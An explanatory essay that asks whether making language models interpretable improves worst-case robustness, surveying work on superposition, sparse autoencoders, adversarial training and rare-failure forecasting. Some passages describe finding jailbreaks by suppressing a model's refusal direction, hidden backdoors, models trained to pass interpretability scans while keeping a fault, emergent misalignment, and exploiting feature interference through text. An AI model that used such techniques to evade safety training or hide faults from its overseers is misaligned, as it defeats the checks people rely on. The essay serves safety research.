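# Whether making large language models more interpretable makes them more robust and predictable in the worst case

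## The argument and the terms it uses

Interpretability research is the part of machine learning that studies how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The developers of a large language model, a network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choose its architecture, data and training procedure. An optimisation algorithm then sets its billions of numerical weights, so people have to work out afterwards what those weights compute. A model is interpretable to the degree that people can correctly say what its parts represent and how they produce its behaviour.

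Interest in interpretability is partly scientific, but much of the funding and urgency comes from an argument about safety. A model's output depends on latent factors, also called features, which are properties of the input or the task that the model represents internally, such as the language of a text or the harmfulness of a request. According to the argument, developers who know these factors can make the model more robust, so that its behaviour stays acceptable when inputs change, and can better predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Proponents expect the largest benefit for worst-case behaviour, which is what a model does on the inputs where it does the most harm, however rare those inputs are.

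Several arguments hide in that one, and some ask far more of interpretability than others. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

As a model processes text, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. At any one layer and token, the activations form a vector, a point in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. In language models, a few neurons are monosemantic, responding to one concept, but most are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. The obvious approach of studying neurons one at a time therefore mostly works poorly.

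*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a different unit, the direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. The standard illustration uses vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

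A hundred-dimensional space can hold only a hundred mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions by a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because an active feature makes the features that overlap with it look faintly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks with synthetic data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two.

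To undo superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. An encoder produces the list, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up directions from a learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries. Each entry, or latent, is a candidate feature, which people or another language model label by reading the texts on which it is most active. A transcoder is built the same way but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. It therefore imitates the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point.

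A dictionary's reconstructions of a model's activations are imperfect, and they leave out information the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When the experimenters replaced real activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

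A linear probe looks for a concept chosen in advance. A researcher collects labeled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they can only find concepts that someone thought to label. They also detect only correlation, so a probe may find information in the activations that the model never uses. Steering tests directly whether the model uses it. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, or removes it, and checks whether the output changes. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic, the company Amodei heads. Its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of their model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated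 conversations.

### Average loss and maximum loss

Training makes a model good on average. A loss function L scores how bad the model's output is on an input x with correct answer y, and the optimiser looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss over the data distribution D small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

An input that turns up once in ten million draws adds almost nothing to this expectation, however bad the output. The worst case is the maximum of L over all inputs that users or attackers may supply, and it can be terrible even when the average is excellent. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger describes a particularly concerning failure for advanced systems, in which a model performs well on the training distribution but behaves unacceptably on some input in deployment.

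Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker into the training problem for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here S is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image, for instance any change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that does the most damage. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters for which even that change does little damage. Adversarial training alternates between the two. The objective is still an average over images, with the worst case taken in a small neighbourhood around each.

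If the inner loss is small for a given image, no allowed change fools the network on it. This guarantee covers only changes in S and depends on having found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves S. They started the search from 100,000 random points for each of five images and found no outliers among the peaks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. Such a search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

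Choosing S is harder for language models. An image with slightly altered pixels is still recognisably the same image, but a user can type anything into a language model, and a dangerous prompt need not resemble any prompt in the test set. The relevant set is therefore close to all possible text.

Even without an attacker, ordinary testing misses rare failures by simple arithmetic. Take a model that fails on one prompt in ten million, and a developer who tests it on 100,000 prompts drawn in the same way as real use. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

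$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. The other 99% of the time the developer gets a clean report. Over a billion uses, the same model fails about 100 times. Nor does the clean report bound the damage very tightly. With no failures in 100,000 tries, the conventional 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three in 100,000, which would allow 30,000 failures in a billion uses. To have a 95% chance of catching the one-in-ten-million failure, the developer would need roughly 30 million test prompts.

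This gap between evaluation and deployment is realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed use runs to billions a day. They give each query an elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and define the aggregate risk over n queries as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). If every pᵢ is one in ten million, the formula gives the figures above.

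Their paper also matters here because its method forecasts rare failures without looking inside the model. The method estimates pᵢ for each test query, rescales the ten highest values, and fits a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives the highest pᵢ to expect in a much larger deployment. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the highest single-query risk, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, but an inventive attacker's queries will not. Still, anyone who says that looking inside a model reveals failures that testing misses now has to show that it does better than this black-box method, which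 uses only inputs and outputs.

### Four claims

The safety argument for interpretability runs together four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others where they were.

The shared-cause claim is that whatever makes a model hard to interpret also makes it fragile, so reducing one reduces the other. The usual candidate is superposition, which makes neurons polysemantic. It also causes interference between overlapping features, which could let an attacker disturb one feature by changing others. Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence from toy networks that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier.

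The claim helps in practice only if superposition accounts for a good share of real fragility and developers can reduce superposition without losing too much performance. In the toy networks, a penalty on the size of the activations easily removes it, but the network then performs worse at its task. Elhage and colleagues expected this loss to be severe in large models, because language models seem to hold a vast number of sparse features. A sparse autoencoder fitted after training helps people understand the model but doesn't change its weights, so the model is exactly as fragile as before. Only methods that change the model itself can improve both interpretability and robustness by reducing superposition.

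The prediction claim is that people who know a model's internals can foresee failures that testing misses. Amodei argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because they cannot see the model's mechanisms. Amodei's main example is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because people can currently discover each one only by trying it.

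According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers hope to predict how users might get round safeguards, and when a hidden backdoor, a bias or an adversarial example will cause bad behaviour that evaluations did not trigger. Researchers have had modest successes. They have found internal signatures that predict how likely a model is to hallucinate, and one team found a single direction that governs whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Another team then searched for jailbreaks by looking for prompts that suppress this direction. This kind of prediction is useful because it directs the search to where failures are likely, but it also helps an attacker who has the weights.

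The prediction claim holds only if a failure leaves some trace that people can read beforehand, and if people can reliably infer a model's behaviour from its mechanisms. Knowing that a model has a feature for deception is little help in predicting when it will deceive, because any model that can summarise a spy novel needs such a feature.

Repair goes beyond foreseeing a failure to removing it, by training or editing the parts of the model that cause it. In Amodei's medical analogy, a scan finds the problem, developers treat it with training, and a second scan shows whether the treatment worked. This assumes that developers can change the parts responsible without damaging much else. Sharkey and colleagues warn that knowledge and capabilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, which would make it difficult to remove one without affecting others. They also cite evidence that the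 usual safety training makes shallow changes that further training can easily undo. If developers have trained the model to produce a clean scan, the second scan is weaker evidence than the first, because the training may have hidden the fault from the scan instead of removing it.

Both claims now appear in marketing. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, promises customers on its sales page *Large Language Models* that they will be able to "Predict how your model will fail before deployment" and correct failures without retraining from scratch. This promise should be treated with caution because it comes from a seller. The page reports that training Google's Gemma 3 12B with probes as a source of reward cut hallucinations by 58%. It also reports that another project used probes to trace a harmful behaviour to particular training data, and that removing the data reduced the behaviour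 by 63%. These would be good results for a product, but they are reductions in average frequency, and reductions of this size do little to prevent a rare catastrophe. If the 58% cut applied in full to the one-in-ten-million failure above, 42 of the 100 failures in a billion uses would remain. The page also gives no reason to think that rare failures fall at the same rate as common ones.

The most ambitious claim, the guarantee claim, is that understanding a model makes it possible to bound its behaviour on all inputs. Amodei writes of bounding the range of possible errors and, more boldly, suggests that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks". Elhage and colleagues want confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. The strictest form of guarantee is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model has some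 property on every input in a specified set. Sharkey and colleagues judge this well beyond current methods for large general models. They cite a proof of accuracy bounds for a single-layer transformer on a synthetic task, which researchers produced only with great difficulty.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

The guarantee claim, unlike the others, requires knowledge of the whole model. If an auditor reports that some component responds to requests about biological weapons, one example is enough to prove it. The auditor can show the component and demonstrate with steering that it affects the output, without understanding the rest of the network. But if the auditor reports that no component carries knowledge about biological weapons, any unexamined part could prove the report wrong. Alignment researchers sometimes call the first standard best-case transparency, which means understanding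 a part that someone has picked out, and the second worst-case transparency, which means knowing whether a property occurs anywhere in the model.

Elhage and colleagues proposed meeting the harder standard by listing every feature. Such a list would cover dangers nobody had thought of, which neither a test set nor a probe can do. In a network without superposition whose features line up with its neurons, researchers could complete the list by examining each neuron in turn. In a network with superposition, there are more features than neurons and their directions overlap, so researchers cannot find and subtract one direction at a time without distorting the others. This is why Elhage and colleagues treat a method for listing all features as equivalent to a solution to superposition. With a complete list, researchers could also unfold the compressed activations into those of a larger network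 in which each feature has its own neuron.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those numbers, Anthropic found about 3% of a complete list of features. If a model had one dangerous feature and the search had sampled features at random, the chance of missing it would be 97%. The real chance is probably higher, because sparse autoencoders learn from examples and so tend to find common features first. A feature that matters on one prompt in ten million would appear about once in ten million training prompts, which is very likely too rare for the autoencoder to learn it.

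Even a complete list of features would not be enough, as Elhage and colleagues concede in a note. A model that understands the world will represent unsavoury things, so they don't expect to be able to say that it has no deception feature. They suggest aiming for a subtler claim, for instance that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. Researchers would then have to examine the connections between features, and a billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, while circuits can involve many more than two features. The dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and no labelled feature describes that part. Researchers can set this remainder aside when showing that a mechanism exists, but not when claiming that one is absent, because the mechanism could be there.

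Weaker claims about what a model lacks may be easier to establish. Sharkey and colleagues think that if researchers could identify all of a network's components, even rough descriptions might show that none of them relates to biological weapons, and that the model probably could not give instructions for making them. They call this "enumerative safety". It still requires a complete decomposition of the network, and the teams best placed to attempt one, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since turned to nearer-term goals (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026; *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

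### What every version takes for granted

All four claims depend on two assumptions wherever they rely on features that people have found and labelled. The first, called faithfulness, is that the factors in the explanation are the ones the model computes with. The second is that the explanation stays faithful on inputs nobody has tried.

Faithfulness is easy to overestimate because convincing explanations are easy to produce. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. Other researchers found plausible interpretations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. A researcher who sees a theme in the top twenty examples therefore has only a hypothesis, and still has to test it with steering or some other intervention.

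The second assumption bears more directly on the worst case. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers extract to explain how a model performs a task. A circuit can approximate the full model's average performance over a dataset and still be a poor guide to what the model does on any single example. Like a low training loss, a good average match can hide errors, and those errors may well fall on the unusual inputs that someone wanted explained.

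The tools also have gaps that come from their data. According to the same review, sparse autoencoders fitted to ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those fitted to chat transcripts have them. Researchers noticed this gap because refusal is common and they were looking for it. There may be no transcripts to fit for a behaviour that has never appeared in testing. Elhage and colleagues recognised early that useful statements about safety need explanations that hold across the full input distribution and outside it, not just on a narrow slice of inputs.

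## Adversarial examples and superposition in image classifiers and toy models

The oldest evidence for the shared-cause claim comes from image classifiers. By 2019 several groups had noticed that adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, also makes networks easier to interpret.

The effect is easiest to see in the input gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the network's score for some class. If a researcher repeatedly changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog to raise the score for "cat", an ordinary network produces a grainy picture of the same dog, while an adversarially trained one produces something like a cat. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) showed that it is not specific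 to adversarial training by also finding it under randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite a 2019 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarial training also changes networks internally, giving them neurons that match concepts people recognise.

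The title of that paper is a reply to an earlier one by Ilyas and colleagues, also from 2019, which called adversarial examples features. They argued that an ordinary network relies partly on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see, and that a tiny perturbation can flip such a pattern. To test this, they perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary images correctly. If they are right, fragility and opacity share a cause, but it lies in the data and has little to do with superposition. A perfect list of the network's features would still include the brittle ones, which people would have no name for.

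### Training for readable gradients

If robustness and readability share a cause, training a network for readability should also make it more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised large input gradients during training. The networks resisted adversarial examples built to fool other networks, and people rated their remaining mistakes under attack as more reasonable. But small gradients make a network robust whether or not anyone can read it, because a small change δ to the input moves the output by roughly the gradient times δ.

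Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the effect of readable gradients from that of small ones. They trained networks to have small gradients that also pointed in the same direction as a readable target map, and these networks were more robust than those trained only to have small gradients. However, the target maps came from an adversarially trained teacher network, so the new networks may have inherited its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that smoother, more readable maps from the same kind of teacher worked better still, especially against large perturbations. This is some evidence that readability itself helps, but a smoothed map averages the teacher's gradients over many noisy copies of an image, so it may also transfer more of the teacher's robustness.

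The cleanest test is *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022). It adds to the usual training loss a penalty on the angle between the network's gradient for each class and a target direction, and uses no robust teacher or perturbed images. In the simplest version, the target for "ship" points from the current image towards one arbitrary training picture of a ship. In the most principled version, the target comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One attack limits the total size of the change to an image, and the other limits the change to each pixel.

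| Training method | Clean images | Total-size attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, against total-size attacks | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, against per-pixel attacks | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

These are large gains for a method that never trains on an attack, though accuracy on clean images fell by about 15 points. Robustness also grew as Ganz and colleagues increased the weight of the gradient penalty. When they doubled the size limit of the total-size attack, the diffusion version was 30.4% accurate, compared with 18.8% for the network adversarially trained on the smaller attack.

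The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on understanding. A gradient that points at one arbitrary photograph of a ship shows very little about why the network classifies an image as a ship, but training with such gradients brought most of the robustness. A simpler explanation is the distance between the data and the boundary between classes. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Ganz and colleagues found that ordinary training left this boundary close to the data, while their method pushed it well away. Accuracy under attack was 0% with ordinary training and 75.5% with their method. A network whose gradients point towards real images of other classes may be robust because an attacker has to change an image more to get it misclassified, and the readability of its gradients may be a by-product.

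*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier studies disagreed about the link between interpretability and robustness, although its own interpretability-based training did defend against attacks. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect gradient alignment and accuracy differently, so making a model more robust does not always make it easier to interpret.

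All of these experiments also measure a limited kind of interpretability. Ganz and colleagues judged gradients by eye because the field had no accepted metric for how well gradients align with human perception. People can use a readable gradient to see which pixels matter for one decision, but the safety argument depends on understanding what the network's internal parts represent.

### How interference adds up

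Superposition offers an explanation that does concern internal parts. The derivation is short. Suppose a network reads off a target feature by projecting its activation vector onto that feature's direction, and suppose m other features each overlap with the target by e. If an attacker raises feature i by δᵢ, the reading for the target moves by the sum of all the δᵢe. Let the attacker's total budget be r, so that the squares of the δᵢ may add up to at most r². The best use of the budget is to spread it evenly, with each δᵢ equal to r/√m, and the target then moves by

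$$m \cdot \frac{r}{\sqrt{m}} \cdot e = r\,e\,\sqrt{m}.$$

With m = 100, e = 0.1 and r = 1, each of the hundred features rises by only 0.1 and contributes only 0.01, but together they move the target by 1. Using the whole budget on a single feature would move it by 0.1. Networks suppress ordinary interference with a negative bias, which lowers the reading by a fixed amount before a ReLU turns negative values into zero. A bias of −0.5 completely blocks the single-feature attack, but an attack spread evenly over more than 25 features gets through.

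The same arithmetic explains why robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. Random changes of the same total size have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so they typically move the target by about re, or 0.1. The attacker can move it √m times as far, which here is ten times. A developer could stop the attack by setting the bias to −1, but the network would then miss the target whenever it was really present at a strength below 1.

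An attacker could move the target by 1 by adding the target itself to the input, but the picture would then contain the target and the network would be right to report it. Interference lets the attacker change the reading without changing anything relevant in the picture. This is impossible if the overlaps are zero, so the derivation predicts that networks without superposition should be harder to fool. The derivation assumes that the attacker can raise each feature separately. In a real classifier the attacker can only change features through the pixels, so re√m is the geometric upper limit and will often be out of reach. However, Gorton and Lewis point out that an attacker can do this again at each layer, because the false activations from one layer become inputs to the next.

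### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in their toy networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis tested whether making a network robust reduces superposition, which Elhage and colleagues had not tested, and then looked for the same effect in a real image network. Gorton and Lewis both work at Goodfire, which benefits commercially if interpretability and robustness are linked.

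Gorton and Lewis's toy network receives 100 numbers, each the strength of one feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units, and is trained to reconstruct the original 100. They trained 30 versions on data of different sparsity, ranging from every feature always being active to each being active a tenth of the time. The sparser the data, the more features a network packs into its 20 dimensions. They estimated the number of features per dimension by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions, which works here because a learned feature's direction has a length of about one. A result above one means the network is using superposition.

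They then attacked each version with a perturbation 10% as large as the average input, chosen by one gradient step to make the reconstruction worse. The baseline was the version trained on the densest data, which had no superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition. They repeated the test with Elhage and colleagues' attack, which calculates the worst perturbation for each output feature directly from the weights. In that test, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

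Changing sparsity is an imperfect way to vary superposition, because it also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the sparse networks look more robust than they are, since more ReLUs stay inactive when fewer features are active. But a network that represents more features also has more outputs for an attacker to disturb, whether or not those features overlap.

The reverse experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing networks at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Attacks on the ordinary network activated many overlapping features at once, while the robust network activated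 few features on both clean and attacked inputs. This fits the distinction between average and maximum loss. Ordinary training only has to keep interference low on typical inputs, where few features are active together, while adversarial training also has to keep it low on the worst combinations the attack can find.

At a certain sparsity, vulnerability dips even though features per dimension only level off for a while. Networks at this sparsity arrange their features in pairs that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The robust networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their amount. The derivation above suggests why opposite pairs would be fairly safe. Each feature overlaps with only one other, so an attack cannot add up many small contributions,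 and raising the other feature pushes the target's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes it. If this is right, a developer could reduce vulnerability by rearranging features without representing fewer of them, and a single number for superposition is a poor guide to risk.

For their test on real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 classifiers that another team had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One had been trained normally, and the others had been adversarially trained against attacks of increasing size. Gorton and Lewis could not count the networks' true features, which are unknown, so they fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy. They reasoned that activations with more overlapping features are harder to reconstruct. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for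 the more robust networks.

Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but adversarial training could do so by making the activations vary mainly along a few directions. A sparse autoencoder would then reconstruct them more easily even if the overlap between features stayed the same. Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activate more latents than clean ones. In the last stage, the count rose from 126 to 351 for a strong attack that takes many gradient steps, but only to 128 for a weaker one-step attack. The comparison includes no random noise of the same size, so some of the increase may come from the images being unusual rather than from interference.

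The biggest gap, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they could change superposition and measure the effect on robustness only in toy networks. In real networks, they could only make the network more robust and then measure its superposition. A developer who hopes to gain robustness by reducing superposition needs the first experiment done on a real network. The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence. In the text, Gorton and Lewis make the more defensible claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one.

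### Predicting attacks from feature geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use the overlaps to predict which perturbation an attacker will choose. Their toy network receives several pieces of evidence for each of k classes and has to name the class with the largest total. All the evidence passes through a layer with m dimensions, so the classes have to overlap when m is smaller than k. After any perturbation, the experimenters can add up the evidence again to check whether the right answer has changed. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right answer.

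Let W be the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and let wⱼ be the direction along which the network reads evidence for class j. A perturbation δ raises the score of class k relative to class j by (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀWδ. For a fixed size of δ, this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

In the trained networks, this perturbation changes the evidence for a third class i by an amount roughly proportional to wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ). If wᵢ is perpendicular to both wⱼ and wₖ, the best attack leaves the evidence for class i alone. If wᵢ overlaps with them, the best attack also changes evidence unrelated to either class, which looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the overlaps.

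Attacks found by ordinary gradient search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This match should be expected because the network is linear up to its class scores, which makes the formula the gradient of the difference between two scores.

The tests that vary the amount of overlap are more informative. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The few errors in that setting are presumably inputs that the network got wrong anyway, or perturbations that changed the right answer. Two teams using different tasks have found that toy networks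 with more overlap are more vulnerable.

Shared geometry may also explain transfer, where an attack built for one network often fools another. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks separately on synthetic data with uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

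Stevinson and colleagues then moved to vision transformers, image networks with the same basic architecture as language models. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output, which let them read the class directions from the output weights without a sparse autoencoder. For each successful attack, they compared the overlaps between classes with the attack's effect on classes that were neither its source nor its target. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap can also matter in networks that weren't designed to be narrow. Without the added layer, stronger weight decay (a common training penalty on large weights) reduced the activations from 29 effective dimensions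 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

This is progress on predicting the form of an attack, but the same experiments give little reason to expect that less overlap between classes will make an image classifier robust. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the layer from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width, so they present the result as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity. But the result also fits the possibility that removing most of the interference at the output does almost nothing for robustness. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the attack overturned about 80% of the correct answers in the narrowest network and about 85% in the widest. Once attackers could no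 longer exploit overlap between classes, they evidently found another weakness, which may have been superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment left unchanged, or something of a different kind. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they say that attacks find whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

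Stevinson and colleagues also found a limit on how far the predictions carry over between networks. Vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 ended up with similar class arrangements in each run. When they instead started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement differed from run to run. A defender would then have to compute the overlaps separately for each network. Large language models are all extensively pretrained, so this case may be more relevant to them.

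### When adversarial training adds features

The superposition account predicts that adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a wider range of networks and found that it often doesn't.

They needed a measure that works without knowing the true features. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer, compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and define the number of effective features as

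$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above one means the layer represents more features than it can hold without interference. In 100 toy networks where the true value was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

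Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of many sizes on image tasks with two to ten classes, using adversarial training of increasing strength. The number of effective features grew on two-class tasks, sometimes doubling, but fell by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. However, networks with only eight hidden units lost features on every task, and networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in late layers grew up to fourfold. The late layers showed no such growth in a version a quarter as wide.

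They conclude that the outcome depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. Adversarial training adds features that help with defence if the network has spare capacity. Otherwise, the network has to drop some features, as the superposition account predicts. They can't explain some exceptions, such as networks in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

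This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results. A toy network that has to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions is short of capacity by design, and classifying ImageNet's thousand classes requires far more of a ResNet18's capacity than classifying CIFAR-10's ten. Bereska and colleagues could therefore expect a reduction in both of Gorton and Lewis's settings too. In real networks, one team also measured reconstruction error while the other measured the spread of activation over latents, and these may not change together. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement is real.

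More effective features need not mean more interference. Bereska and colleagues report growth relative to the same network without adversarial training. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 50 effective features to 100, all of them can still be perpendicular. F, the measure of effective features, can also rise when a network starts to use its existing features more equally, because it depends on how evenly activation is spread. Bereska and colleagues advise using F only for comparisons, since it depends on how well the autoencoder works and treats features as independent when they are often correlated.

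Even so, these results contradict the simple version of the shared-cause claim. Some networks became more robust while representing more features, so lower superposition cannot be the only way to make networks robust, or the whole reason robust networks are easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may instead replace shortcut features that people can't interpret with richer ones that they can. That would match the explanation Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019.

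### From pixels to tokens

For language models, the evidence so far makes the shared-cause claim plausible but gives little indication of how much of their fragility superposition explains. Language models certainly meet the claim's precondition, which is that they have more features to represent than dimensions to represent them in. Stevinson and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 8B has to choose between more than 128,000 tokens using a 4,096-dimensional vector, which is over 31 tokens per dimension. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, Bereska and colleagues measured about 20 times as many effective features as neurons in one early layer.

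The attack doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the derivation relies on a hundred changes of 0.1 each, and a token can't be changed by a fraction. Replacing one token with another moves many features at once, by amounts the attacker can't adjust. This rules out the imperceptible perturbations of the image case, but the protection is limited because an attacker can type anything. Twenty freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 give about 10¹⁰² different strings, and some of them may well push many overlapping features the same way. Discrete inputs make such strings harder to find, but they don't usefully limit the effect of a string once someone has found it.

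*Signal in the Noise* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It used sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, to find pairs of features that have unrelated meanings but interfere with each other. Interventions on the prompt, single tokens, features and neurons then shifted the models' next-token predictions. Patterns common to both models also worked on larger ones. People can therefore exploit interference in language models through text, although shifting a prediction is much less serious than a jailbreak.

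Overlap between features may also matter during training. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad data, such as faulty health advice, makes a model behave harmfully in general. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, the features tied to such data were closer to features for harmful behaviour than the features tied to harmless data were. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced the misalignment by 34.5%. These results give the shared-cause claim some support, but the failure comes from the training data rather than from an adversary's input.

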